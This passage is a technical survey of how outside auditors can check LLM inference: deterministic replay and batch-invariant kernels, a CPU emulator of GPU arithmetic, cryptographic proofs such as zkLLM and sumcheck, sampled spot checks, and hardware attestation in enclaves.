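A stack is non-deterministic if the same request can produce different bits with an unchanged set-up. It is non-invariant if its bits depend on conditions such as batch size or GPU type, but repeat when those conditions stay the same. An auditor can replay a request on a non-invariant stack by recreating the recorded conditions, but even a perfect record of the set-up doesn't guarantee the same bits on a non-deterministic one.

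Both effects usually come from the order of addition. Suppose three groups of GPU threads have computed the partial sums 16,777,216, 1 and 1, and each group adds its result to a shared 32-bit total that starts at zero. Many kernels do this with an atomic addition, an instruction that updates a memory location in one indivisible step. This prevents results from being lost when several groups write at once, but it doesn't control which group goes first. If the large number arrives first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the total is 16,777,216, but if the two ones arrive first, the total is 16,777,218. The order of arrival varies with memory delays, clock speed and temperature, so the kernel is non-deterministic.

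Other kernels store the parts and then add them in a fixed order, which gives the same total on every run. But such a kernel may cut the sum into different parts when the batch size changes. It could return 16,777,216 every time at batch size 1 and 16,777,218 every time at batch size 8. *CoRun* (2026) calls a kernel batch-invariant if a request gets the same output whatever else is in the batch and wherever the request sits in it. The kernel in this example is deterministic but not batch-invariant, because batch invariance is a stronger property than repeatable results at one batch size.

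### Tests on unmodified engines

Cankaya tested how much of the variation in ordinary inference is real non-determinism. Cankaya ran unmodified versions of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers on rented NVIDIA GPUs, with no special settings for determinism and prompts that were typically 10,000 tokens long. Cankaya compared log-probabilities, key vectors and sometimes the hidden states between layers, using a distance that is zero only if two runs agree exactly. For the decode stage, Cankaya fed the same tokens into each run, so one different token couldn't change everything after it.

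With the set-up fixed, almost every model gave identical results. In one series, Qwen2.5-7B processed a prompt ten times on each of seven GPU products, at three batch sizes, and the ten runs on each product never differed. Large mixture-of-experts models such as GLM-4.6 also repeated exactly in vLLM, with contexts of about 120,000 tokens. Cankaya then changed one condition at a time:

| Change | Effect on the results |
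|---|---|
| Another card of the same GPU product | None |
| H100 to H200 | None |
| A100 to A40, L40S or H100 | Different |
| Consecutive layers spread over 1, 2 or 4 GPUs | None |
| CUDA 12.8 to 12.9, on the A100 | None |
| CUDA 11.8 to 12.1, on the A100 | Hidden states differ by 1 to 5 per cent |
| Batch size | Usually different, but not in prefill above about 4,000 tokens |

The A40 and the A100 gave different results although both are NVIDIA Ampere GPUs, so a record has to name the exact product. The shapes of the matrices explain the batch-size result. In prefill, the number of rows is the batch size times the prompt length, so long prompts lead to the same choice of kernel at any batch size. In decode, each request adds only one row. Neighbouring batch sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave identical results in decode, but less often as the text got longer.

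Some models with integer-quantized weights were exceptions. Qwen3 8B in a 4-bit format called GPTQ gave identical results on repeated runs with Marlin, vLLM's usual kernel for that format. When Cankaya switched Marlin off, vLLM fell back on an older kernel, ExLlama, whose source code contains atomic additions, and the log-probabilities differed between runs. Kimi-K2-Thinking also varied between runs, which Cankaya traced to the unpacking of its 4-bit weights. Atomic additions were the only source of real non-determinism in the study, and Cankaya considers them rare in modern engines.

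### Emulating a GPU on a CPU

An auditor with the same GPU and software can replay a request by rerunning the closed components, without needing to understand them. But a government checking a rival's data centre may not want to rely on the same foreign chips, so Cankaya wrote an emulator in C and Python that predicts a GPU's results bit for bit on an ordinary processor.

The emulator reproduces the tensor cores using the arithmetic that Khattak and Mikaitis, among others, had worked out by probing. Cankaya ran the GPU's instructions for powers of two, reciprocals and reciprocal square roots on every possible input and saved the answers in tables, so the emulator no longer needs a GPU.

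Because the cuBLAS library is closed, Cankaya had to catalogue its kernels. cuBLAS has an interface that shows which kernel it would choose for a given matrix shape, but not how that kernel adds. Cankaya queried it for hundreds of thousands of shapes and matched each kernel to one of four patterns of addition. The catalogue takes up only a few megabytes, and an auditor has to build it once for each GPU product.

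The emulator also has to reproduce many smaller details. It rounds to bf16 wherever the GPU writes an intermediate result to memory in that format. It adds numbers in a normalization layer in the same order as PyTorch, and that order changes between PyTorch versions. It also has to use the cosines from NVIDIA's maths library, because a CPU's library returns slightly different ones.

Cankaya tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B, a model with 36 layers, and compared it with real GPUs running either cuBLAS or CUTLASS, NVIDIA's open-source library of matrix kernels. Most of the tests covered the feed-forward block, the part of each layer that processes every token separately.

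| GPU | Differences from CUTLASS | Differences from cuBLAS |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | None | None |
| L40S | None | None |
| H100 | None | None from 250 tokens up; 37.9 per cent of values in one multiplication at 100 tokens |
| L40 | None | 42.1 per cent of the block's outputs at 256 tokens and 16.7 per cent at 8,000, without the catalogue |

The reported zero differences on all four GPUs is therefore accurate for the feed-forward block with CUTLASS. PyTorch normally uses cuBLAS, and Cankaya reports no comparison on the L40 that used the catalogue. The differing values were usually one or two units apart in the last digit, but any difference makes an exact check fail. Cankaya gives detailed results for the attention block and the whole model only on the A100. The attention test compared 71 million intermediate values at 4,000 tokens and found no differences. The whole model also matched exactly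 on inputs of 32 and 250 tokens.

The H100 failure came from the proprietary nvjet kernels, which cuBLAS sometimes chooses for short inputs. The emulator also handles only dense models, in which every token passes through all the weights, while most frontier models are mixtures of experts. Cankaya read the code that assigns tokens to experts in Qwen3 and found no arithmetic that the emulator lacks, but hasn't extended the emulator to these models. The study also doesn't cover training, where some kernels use atomic additions, including one version of FlashAttention-3's backward pass, which computes how the weights should change.

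Emulation is slow, but an auditor can check a random sample. Cankaya considers a sample of 3,200 requests, each 6,000 tokens long, to a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. If the provider misreports 0.1 per cent of requests, the sample has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one. Recomputing the sample would take about three large server processors a day, or thirty with a tenfold allowance for the emulator's overhead. For 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens, Cankaya gives 275 processors before overhead, but this assumes they run at peak speed. At the 60 per cent utilisation assumed for the smaller sample, the number is about 460, or 4,600 with the overhead.

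### Five facts to record

If the stack uses no floating-point atomic additions, an auditor can reproduce the numbers inside the model from the five facts on Cankaya's list: the GPU product, the deployed weights, the split across GPUs, the software versions and the batch size at each pass. The first four rarely change while a service is running, and the batch size adds one whole number per pass to the provider's records. If a pass mixes prefill and decode, the provider also has to record each request's stage and length. To reproduce the text as well, the auditor needs the sampling method, its settings and the seed.

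Exact replay can check parts of this record that an approximate replay can't. Cankaya replayed requests on a different generation of GPU and compared the difference caused by each false declaration with the difference caused by the GPU change alone. Declaring the wrong 4-bit format produced a difference 21 to 27 times as large as the GPU change did, and declaring the wrong attention method produced one 5 to 10 times as large. The auditor couldn't have detected a wrong batch size, a wrong number of GPUs sharing each layer or a wrong Marlin setting, because each produced a difference about as large as the GPU change did.

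### What other groups have confirmed

Other researchers have reproduced parts of this work. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes a separate CPU simulator of tensor-core multiplication that matched real GPUs on 100,000 random pairs of 16 × 16 matrices. It leaves simulating a whole model to future work.

Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, wrote open Triton kernels that add numbers in the same order as cuBLAS. To find where cuBLAS divides a sum, they used huge numbers that cancel, as earlier researchers had done with tensor cores. In one case, cuBLAS split a sum of 576 products into three parts of 192. On NVIDIA's GB300, the Triton kernels matched cuBLAS on all but 60 of 110,813 random matrix shapes, and a fault in cuBLAS caused the 60 mismatches. Yang and colleagues report the same agreement on the GB200 and H100. The H100 result should cover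 any nvjet kernels among the shapes they tried. Auditors can therefore read code that does the same arithmetic as a closed library.

None of these groups reran Cankaya's emulator, so the evidence for an exact match across a whole model still comes from one researcher. There is more support for the basic finding that inference gives the same output when the conditions are fixed. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a modified engine that replayed seeded replies from Llama-3.1-70B exactly, even with other requests in the batch.

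### Kernels that ignore the batch

A provider can avoid recording batch sizes by using batch-invariant kernels. For attention over 1,000 earlier tokens, a lightly loaded GPU might divide the work into four parts of 250 tokens and a busy one into two parts of 500, which rounds the sum differently. A batch-invariant kernel always uses parts of the same size, say 256 tokens, and adds them in the same order. This sometimes leaves part of the GPU idle.

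Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab published batch-invariant kernels in 2025. According to Yang and colleagues, the matrix multiplications ran about 20 per cent slower than cuBLAS. DeepSeek then made its V4 model batch-invariant in both training and inference. It replaced cuBLAS with its own library and, where possible, stopped dividing single sums among groups of threads. Cankaya cites DeepSeek's claim that this adds little overhead overall and almost none in decode.

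Measurements of whole serving systems have been less favourable. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which only one of the 11 requests in a batch needed repeatable output. The engine had to use the slower kernels for the whole batch, and total throughput fell by 56 per cent. Xin and colleagues measured the deterministic modes built into vLLM and SGLang, another open-source engine, and found that each output token took 1.6 to 10 times as long as in normal operation.

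Much of this slowdown may be avoidable. Xin and colleagues point out that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs can change when the engine switches between kernels according to the batch. The deterministic modes prevent this by allowing only one conservative kernel for each operation. Detent instead keeps the fast kernels and holds constant the few values that would make the engine switch. After tuning for each level of load, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the shape of the batch and leaves the kernels unchanged, which added 5.4 to 6.9 per cent to latency in groups of four requests. The developers of each method reported these figures, so they may not hold for every service.

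It is hard to tell from source code which kernels will give identical bits. Xin and colleagues found that 18 settings of one mixture-of-experts kernel did, while two settings of an attention kernel gave different values for 31 of 32 log-probabilities. Yang and colleagues wrote a program that compares the order of addition in compiled kernels without running them. Across more than 51,000 compiled versions on the GB300, hardware tests confirmed every match the program reported. A provider could use such a tool to switch to a faster kernel without breaking replay.

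Batch-invariance also prevents the auditor from using a reply's bits to check the declared batch size, because the bits are the same at every size. A provider could secretly add its own requests to each batch without leaving a trace in the replies. Cankaya suggests that parties worried about hidden computation could require kernels that aren't batch-invariant.

### EigenAI's replay service

EigenAI, a service from the company Eigen Labs, makes replay part of the product. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, describe how it works:

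1. The customer signs a request that fixes the software package, GPU type, driver version, sampling settings and seed.
2. The provider runs the request and publishes the encrypted request and reply, along with a signed receipt that contains a hash of each.
3. For a limited time, anyone can challenge the result.
4. After a challenge, a committee reruns the request inside protected hardware and votes on whether the output is identical, byte for byte.
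5. If fewer than two thirds of the votes confirm the output, the provider loses money that it deposited beforehand.

The engine is based on llama.cpp, with kernels that avoid atomic additions and always add in the same order. In a test with 1,000 prompts on two H100 machines, the hashes of the prompt, logits and tokens matched in all 10,000 runs. They also matched when Alves and colleagues raised or lowered the batch size by 20 per cent, a mild test because a busy service's batches can vary far more. Results from an A100 and an H100 never matched, because the logits differed by about 10<sup>-7</sup>, which is enough to change a hash. Each request therefore has to name one type of GPU.

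Alves and colleagues report that the matrix kernels run at 95 to 99 per cent of cuBLAS's speed, and that complete replies take 1.8 per cent longer, at a batch size of 8. These are the company's own figures. Some operations still go through cuBLAS, with settings that forbid atomic additions, but they plan to replace these calls with open code. During testing, they also found that faulty memory made results vary, so they now require error-correcting memory. Any honest person who reruns a request can detect a false reply, and slightly more than a third of the committee's votes is enough to penalise the provider. Dishonest members with that many votes could also penalise a provider whose reply was correct. Alves and colleagues rule this out by assuming that at least two thirds of the voting power is honest.

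### Does replay demand control of the whole stack?

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, June 2026) is a draft design for checking AI data centres under a treaty between rival states. It relies on exact replay, and a reader commented that the draft greatly understates what this requires. Every part of the stack has to behave repeatably: the framework, the maths libraries, the communication between chips, the compiler's automatic tuning and every custom kernel. Much of this is closed vendor code that the provider can't change, and any update can alter the output bits without warning, so the provider would have to freeze the stack or keep revalidating it. The reader expected this to slow both honest and forbidden work and to drive serious users to unmonitored machines.

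Cankaya replied that inference engines already give repeatable results under fixed conditions, and that anyone can test this by running the same request again. In Cankaya's experience, atomic additions are the only exception, and developers already have reason to remove them because unrepeatable results make training unstable. Someone replaying the computation needs to know little beyond the order of addition, which reveals hardly any trade secrets. The reader conceded the point about inference and called it less of a burden than expected.

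The test results support that concession, but the worry about updates is still partly justified. Changing from CUDA 11.8 to 12.1 altered the results, so a provider has to log each update and the auditor has to keep a copy of every version in use. This is manageable for an auditor with the same GPUs but harder for one who relies on an emulator, because someone has to work out the new order of addition each time a kernel changes.

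The reader still doubted that replay would work for training, where repeatable results aren't the default and each step starts from the result of the one before. An auditor can recompute one reply out of a billion, but recomputing step 50,000 of a training run requires the full state of the model after step 49,999. If the provider saved these states at intervals, the auditor could rerun the steps between two of them, though each state is very large. DeepSeek's V4 shows that repeatable training is possible at large scale, but not that an outsider can check it without large computing resources.

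### What a match establishes

If the recomputed bits match, the auditor can conclude that the output came from the declared configuration or another that produces the same bits. For example, Cankaya's results imply that replay can't distinguish an H100 from an H200 or verify the batch size in a long prefill. Wrong weights or a lower precision would almost certainly change the bits.

A match doesn't show that the declared configuration is correct. For example, the top-k fault in Claude came from a compiled search that sometimes dropped the most probable token. An auditor who reran the same compiled program under the same conditions would presumably have gotten the same wrong output.

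In another example, Yang and colleagues found that for some very long sums, the cuBLAS library adds up a whole number of blocks and leaves out the remainder. When it multiplied two matrices with 11,528 products in each sum, it left out the last eight products of each sum. An auditor who replayed the calculation with the same version of cuBLAS would lose the same eight and report a match. This fault may seldom affect language models, because the dimensions of most models' layers are multiples of 64, and 11,528 is eight more than a multiple of 64.

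An emulator can copy faults too. Cankaya's tables contain whatever the chip returned, so if one of the chip's instructions gave a badly wrong answer for some input, the table would contain that answer. The kernels that Yang and colleagues wrote follow a description of how the sum should work and include every product, which is why their results differed from cuBLAS's on the 60 faulty shapes.

Replay does catch faults that depend on something outside the record. A kernel that reads leftover memory contents will probably return a different result on replay, and so will a machine with a failing memory chip. Sometimes detection depends on how the auditor recreates the batch. The imaginary engine Y gives the seventh request in a batch of seven the scores of the sixth. If the auditor replays the complete recorded batch on Y, the seventh request gets the same wrong scores, and the results match.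 If the auditor fills the other six places with unrelated text, the seventh request gets the scores of the filler in sixth place, and the results differ. This second method is valid because Cankaya found that the content of neighbouring requests doesn't affect a correct engine. It also protects the other users' privacy.

### A second implementation

To find out whether matching outputs are also correct, the auditor needs an implementation that doesn't share the suspected component. A CPU would have been enough for the top-k fault, since Anthropic's test code gave correct results on one. For the cuBLAS fault, any independently written multiplication routine would do. To cover the whole stack, the auditor would want model code written by different programmers, built with a different compiler and run on a CPU or another manufacturer's chip, preferably in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic.

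The more independent this implementation is, the less likely it is to round the same way as the provider's. Their last digits will differ even when both are correct, so the auditor needs a tolerance again. Whether the tolerance hides a fault depends on the data. If the 11,528 products are random and equally likely to be positive or negative, the eight missing ones typically amount to about 2.6 per cent of the size of the total. Storing a result in bf16 changes it by at most 0.4 per cent, so a sensible tolerance would expose the fault. If all the products are equal, the missing part is only 0.07 per cent of the total, and rounding can hide it.

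Replay still makes this comparison easier. Once the auditor knows that the declared configuration produced a reply, they can examine that configuration on a trusted machine, where they can see all its intermediate values and test as many harsh inputs as time allows. The results apply to the live service as long as its outputs keep matching the replayed ones, but only under the conditions the auditor tried.

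Integer arithmetic would remove the need for a tolerance, because whole numbers add up to the same total in any order as long as they don't overflow. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes an engine that gives the same bits on a CPU or a GPU, with one processor thread or sixteen. Two teams could each write such an engine from the same specification and compare the results exactly. The specification would have to define every step that rescales or shortens a number. The provider would also have to serve the integer version of the model, since its outputs wouldn't match a bf16 version's bit for bit.

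## Cryptographic proofs and hardware attestation

To replay a request, an auditor needs the weights, the full prompt and a copy of the software, and the provider of a closed model won't hand these over. Cryptographic proofs and hardware attestation give evidence about which computation ran without revealing its contents. A proof is data that the provider computes for a reply and anyone can check with a small program. An attestation is a chip's signed statement about the software loaded on it.

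### Turning a model into equations

Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) presented zkLLM, which they believe was the first proof system designed for large language models. They assume that the model's architecture is public and its weights are secret.

The provider starts by publishing a commitment to the weights. A commitment is a short string that reveals nothing about the data but fits only one version of it, so the provider can't change the weights afterwards. zkLLM uses a type of commitment that also lets the provider evaluate certain formulas on the committed weights and prove the results correct without revealing the weights.

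Next, the provider expresses the model as constraints, equations that hold only if every step of the computation is right. The equations add and multiply whole numbers modulo a large prime, a number system called a finite field. Arithmetic in this field needs no rounding, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. To fit a model into the field, zkLLM multiplies each weight and activation by a scale factor and rounds to a whole number. With a factor of 64, for example, 0.3 becomes 19.

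Matrix multiplication suits this format, but the exponentials in a softmax don't. For those, the two parties agree on a table in which each entry encodes an input together with its correct output, and the provider proves that every pair it used is in the table. Suppose the entries have the codes 1, 2 and 3, and the provider used 2, 2 and 3. Then, for any number *X*,

1/(*X* + 2) + 1/(*X* + 2) + 1/(*X* + 3) = 0/(*X* + 1) + 2/(*X* + 2) + 1/(*X* + 3).

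The numerators on the right count how often the provider used each entry. If the provider had used a pair with code 4, the left side would contain 1/(*X* + 4), and no counts could make the two sides equal for every *X*. The auditor therefore tests the equation at one random *X*.

A table of every possible softmax row would be too large to build, so Sun and colleagues split each exponential into factors. If a 16-bit number is 256*a* + *b*, then exp(−(256*a* + *b*)) = exp(−256*a*) × exp(−*b*), so two tables of 256 entries each can replace one table of 65,536.

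### One round of sumcheck

The sumcheck protocol lets an auditor check a long sum without adding it up. Suppose a neuron has the weights 2 and 5 and the inputs 3 and 4, and the provider claims that the neuron's output is 2 × 3 + 5 × 4 = 26. The provider draws one straight line through the weights, *w*(*t*) = 2 + 3*t*, and another through the inputs, *x*(*t*) = 3 + *t*. The lines give the first weight and input at *t* = 0 and the second at *t* = 1. Their product is *g*(*t*) = 6 + 11*t* + 3*t*², so the claim becomes *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 26. All arithmetic is modulo a prime, here 101.

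1. The provider sends the coefficients of *g*: 6, 11 and 3.
2. The auditor checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 6 + 20 = 26.
3. The auditor picks a random number, say 10, and computes *g*(10) = 416, which is 12 modulo 101.
4. The provider states that *w*(10) = 32 and *x*(10) = 13. The auditor confirms that 32 × 13 is also 12 modulo 101.
5. The provider uses the commitment to prove that *w*(10) is 32. The value of *x*(10) depends on the output of the previous layer, so the auditor checks it with another sumcheck on that layer.

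A provider that claimed 27 would have to send a different polynomial, such as 7 + 10*t* + 3*t*². This passes step 2, because 7 + 20 = 27, but at *t* = 10 it gives 3 modulo 101 instead of 12. Two different quadratics agree at two points at most, so a false claim goes undetected with probability at most 2/101. Real systems use fields so large that this probability is negligible.

A sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds, because each round halves the number of terms. To check a whole matrix product, the auditor starts with a random combination of its entries, much as in Freivalds' test. The chain of claims runs backwards through the layers to the prompt.

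A hash of the provider's messages usually replaces the auditor's random choices, so the provider can produce the whole proof alone. The messages described so far leak some information about the weights. A zero-knowledge proof masks the messages with random numbers so that the auditor learns only that the claim is true.

### Integer proofs and floating-point replies

Most providers serve floating-point models, so a proof about integer arithmetic concerns a slightly different model. In the earlier three-token example, the logits of A and B were 2.000 and 2.005. With a scale factor of 64, both round to 128, and the integer model has a tie. If it breaks ties in favour of the earlier token, greedy decoding picks A, while the floating-point model picks B. An honest provider that returned B then can't prove its reply. Song notes that even this failure leaks information, because whether it happens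 depends on hidden activations.

A provider could avoid the problem by serving the integer model, but customers would then get slightly different replies. *Sable* (2026), a proof system for bit-exact inference, fixes every rounding step in the function it proves, so a provider would have to serve a model with exactly those steps. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company called Attestable proves the non-linear operations in floating point but converts all matrix multiplications to integers.

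A valid proof of an integer model establishes that an output matches what that model computes, bit for bit. Only testing can show the auditor how closely the integer model follows the floating-point one.

### What proofs cost

In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes, and checking it took one to three seconds.

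*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports proving about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, which it describes as 20 to 60 times faster than the state of the art. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the proving work over several machines raised the rate to 1,855 tokens a minute.

zkLLM took roughly 0.4 seconds per token to prove a forward pass over about 2,000 tokens. DeepProve's 174 tokens a minute is 0.34 seconds per token, but on a far smaller model, so these figures don't show a simple fall in proving time. DeepProve's main advance is that it proves a complete reply, including every generated token. Gailly and colleagues say that zkLLM proved only particular components, but Sun and colleagues describe zkLLM's proof as covering the entire inference process.

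*Sable* compares systems by their proving time per parameter per token. zkLLM took 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Sable took 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds on a dense 32-billion-parameter model, or 15 to 24 seconds for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve, a different system from Song's FlashProve-Next, took 0.56 picoseconds on a large mixture-of-experts model, counting only the parameters used. FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge, unlike Sable's.

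Much of the improvement may come from better hardware. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports 47.8 seconds for zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model and 2,048 tokens. That is about 3.3 picoseconds per parameter per token, a ninth of the 2024 figure, although the difference in model size may also contribute.

Proving is still much slower than inference. In the same measurements, zkLLM took 341 times as long as plain PyTorch for 1,024 tokens and 249 times as long for 2,048. The ratio fell because doubling the number of tokens increased the proving time by only 42 per cent. Song cites a proving time for FlashProve of 71 to 93 times the prefill time of an optimised vLLM service.

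Attestable claims 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100. If each token uses all 31 billion parameters, that is about 0.61 picoseconds per parameter per token, close to the figures for Sable and FlashProve, which makes the claim plausible. But noze points out that the company hasn't named its proof system or released anything that would let outsiders repeat the test.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI during inference, found that none of the four vendors it studied offered such proofs, and rated the technique as needing more research. *AViD Workshop 2026*, however, calls real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years. With today's systems, a provider could limit the added compute by proving only a sample of its replies, as in the scheme by Guo and colleagues. If a proof takes 100 times as much compute as the inference, proving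 one reply in 1,000 adds 10 per cent to the total.

### Checking samples instead of every step

Some schemes lower the cost much further by checking only part of the computation. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, use a Merkle tree, which hashes all the activations and then combines the hashes in stages until one remains. The provider publishes that last hash and can later reveal any activation with evidence that it was in the tree. The check then follows a random path:

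1. The auditor picks a random neuron in the output layer.
2. The provider reveals its value and the values of all the neurons that feed into it.
3. The auditor recomputes the neuron's value from these inputs and the committed weights.
4. The auditor picks one of the inputs at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until the path reaches the prompt.

Anchuri and colleagues test neurons along a path instead of scattered neurons, which they considered first. A path always includes the late layers and ends at an input that the provider can't alter. In their experiments, a false trace typically went wrong only in the late layers, so testing a neuron from an early layer would probably have missed the error.

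Producing this evidence takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but the scheme doesn't provide zero knowledge or guarantee that every step is correct. Its formal guarantee covers only the substitution of a model that behaves very differently, so it may not cover a quantized copy of the right model, which behaves much like the original. Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge traces in tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B. Their attempts failed, but the tests don't rule out other attacks.

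Sampling can miss a small change. Suppose a provider alters one activation in a layer of 4,096 and correctly computes everything after it from the altered value. Only the altered neuron fails its check, and a path that picks evenly among the layer's neurons has a 1 in 4,096 chance of including it. The auditor would need about 12,300 independent paths for a 95 per cent chance of finding the alteration.

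Anchuri and colleagues also describe a method that uses two providers and assumes at least one is honest. If their answers differ, a referee repeatedly halves the computation to find the first step on which they disagree. For a million steps, this takes about 20 rounds, and the referee recomputes only one step.

In *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to its activations and then opens selected layers. On LLaMA2, this added 0.97 per cent to the provider's inference time, and checking took 0.12 per cent of that time. The method challenges the layers it ranks as most important, so the chance of catching a wrong reply depends on that ranking. It also needs a trusted party to generate the public parameters from a secret, and anyone who kept that secret could forge the evidence.

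*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses commitments in a network of independent machines. Other machines rerun a reply as a single prefill and compare a sample of the internal values, within tolerances fitted to real hardware. The guarantee requires most of the checkers to be honest. Wang and colleagues estimate that checking takes about 1 per cent as much computation as inference, but their formula counts only the prompt, and the checker has to process the reply too. The DiFR paper reports a speed-up of three to five times, which suggests that checking takes a much larger share.

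Song applies sampling to floating-point inference. The serving engine records its intermediate values, and the provider proves that randomly chosen blocks of the computation are correct within a rounding allowance. Each check starts from the inputs that the engine recorded for that block, so rounding errors don't build up from one layer to the next. In tests on five models, no honestly computed block failed the check.

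By default, the guarantee applies only if at least half of the operations in a category, weighted by how much compute they take, are wrong, or at least half of the generated tokens break the sampling rule. It would not cover a provider that replaced 49 per cent of the tokens.

When a hash of the commitment determines the samples, a provider can keep changing the commitment slightly until the hash picks only correct blocks, so the number of samples has to allow for repeated attempts. If half of the blocks are wrong, 105 samples miss them all with probability 2<sup>−105</sup>. Over 2<sup>64</sup> attempts, the provider's chance of success is at most 2<sup>−41</sup>. The scheme takes 105 samples from each of three categories, 315 in all. Lowering the threshold from half of the blocks being wrong to a tenth raises the total to 2,073.

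Song's prototype took 450 seconds on a GPU for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, using 153 samples and an outside source of randomness. The zero-knowledge argument for this version is unfinished. Song also found that, when the check covered only the outputs of the attention step, a provider could skip 34 to 55 per cent of the computation at 16,000 to 32,000 tokens by ignoring words that receive little attention, and still stay within the rounding allowance.

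### What a valid proof establishes

A full proof shows that applying the stated equations to the committed weights and a given input produces the given output. The auditor doesn't need to trust the provider's kernels, compiler or chip, because an error in any of them would produce a result that doesn't satisfy the equations. The imaginary engine Y, which gives the seventh request in a batch the scores of the sixth, couldn't produce a valid proof for the seventh reply.

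The proof doesn't show that the equations describe the right model. If the person who wrote them paired the wrong numbers in the rotary embedding, as vLLM once did, the provider could still prove the faulty result. The proof also doesn't show that the committed weights are the advertised ones. Evaluators can connect the committed weights to the advertised model by testing it under the same commitment that the provider later uses for customers.

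The proof also doesn't cover anything outside the equations, including, in many systems, the chat template, the hidden prompt and the random draw. Song includes all three in the equations, but points out that a proof shows only that the provider has a valid record of the computation, not which machine produced it.

The auditor therefore has to trust the equations, the checking program, the cryptographic assumptions and, in some schemes, the party that generated the public parameters.

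### How attestation works

Attestation usually relies on a trusted execution environment, or enclave. This is a part of a machine that the hardware isolates from everything else on it, including the operator's own software, and whose memory it encrypts. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* cites an industry definition of confidential computing as the protection of data in use inside such an environment. An auditor learns what an enclave is running in three stages:

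1. Measurement at start-up. Each piece of software hashes the next one before starting it. The chip then replaces the value in a protected register with a hash of the old value and the new measurement. A change to any piece therefore changes the final value.
2. Signing. The chip signs the register's value with a secret key that software can't extract. The signature can also cover other data, such as a random number from the auditor, which stops the provider from reusing an old statement.
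3. Comparison. The auditor checks the signature with the chip maker's public key and compares the measured value with an expected one.

Weights usually load after start-up, so the measured program has to hash them and add the result to the signed data. It has to do the same for chat templates and sampling settings. An attestation also describes only one machine, and the router might send a customer's request to another. The enclave therefore creates a key pair, and the attestation covers the public key. The customer encrypts the prompt with that key, so only that enclave can read it.

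### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a prototype that combines these steps to test models. The auditor loads encrypted test code and questions into an enclave, and the provider loads an encrypted model, so neither has to show its material to the other. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score with an attestation that includes the hashes of the model, code and questions. Customers can later use the model in another enclave, which starts serving only if the model's hash matches the tested one. Each reply comes with an attestation that links it to the prompt, the model and the score.

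The prototype can also quantize a model inside an enclave and sign the hashes of the original and quantized versions. An auditor can then accept the quantized weights even though they match no published file. vLLM creates this mismatch when it quantizes a model during loading.

Schnabl and colleagues measured the cost with Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. The enclave ran on CPU cores and used 4-bit weights to save memory, while the GPU used 16-bit weights.

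| Set-up | Tokens per second | Dollars per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | 5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 processor cores | 2.04 | 2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 processor cores | 3.54 | 3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, NVIDIA L40S GPU | 202 | 0.12 | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues summarise the cost of inference in an enclave as 2.2 times that of processor inference and 21.7 times that of GPU inference. But the 21.7 figure compares the GPU with four processor cores outside an enclave. By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

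Most of this overhead comes from running a language model without a GPU, and little comes from the protection itself. On the same number of cores, the enclave was only 10 per cent slower, though it required a machine that cost twice as much per hour. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs with confidential computing to have an overhead as low as five times, but they haven't built one.

### GPUs, large models and physical access

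Attested GPU inference is already on sale. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a service that runs in a protected virtual machine, with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential-computing mode. The main processor also needs protection. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) explains that, with NVIDIA's H100, a program on the main processor handles the plain text, tokenization and weights and launches the GPU's kernels. If that program ran outside the protected virtual machine, a genuine GPU attestation would provide no evidence about the prompt the GPU received.

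The largest models are harder to protect because they have to be split across many GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that confidential computing didn't support several GPUs working together. In May 2026, *AViD Workshop 2026* still described current versions as generally unsuitable for frontier models with several terabytes of weights. Two terabytes would fill at least 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the protection would have to cover every GPU and every connection between them.

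Physical attacks are a known weakness, because someone who can handle the machine, as a provider usually can, may be able to extract its secrets or bypass its protections. According to noze, NVIDIA does not intend the H100's protection to resist sophisticated physical attacks. The workshop summary suggests enclosures that prevent or record tampering. It also describes attestation alone as unlikely to be enough when a hostile state controls the data centre.

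The auditor also has to trust the chip maker, which is awkward when the maker is also the provider. Google, for example, runs an attested service on its own TPUs. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several makers, so that each party can choose which maker to trust. This makes a false result more likely to be noticed, but it also gives attackers more places to steal the model or the test questions, since they only need to break one enclave.

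Cai and colleagues recommended trusted hardware because the software tests they tried failed against determined cheating. Attestation addresses that problem only if the provider can't defeat the hardware, so its value depends on who has access to the machines.

### Anthropic's work on inference verification

Anthropic has worked on both protected inference and ways to trace outputs to a model. According to noze, Anthropic and Pattern Labs published a scheme in June 2025 in which a security chip measures every stage of start-up and a server releases decryption keys only if the measurements match. Anthropic called the scheme an early sketch.

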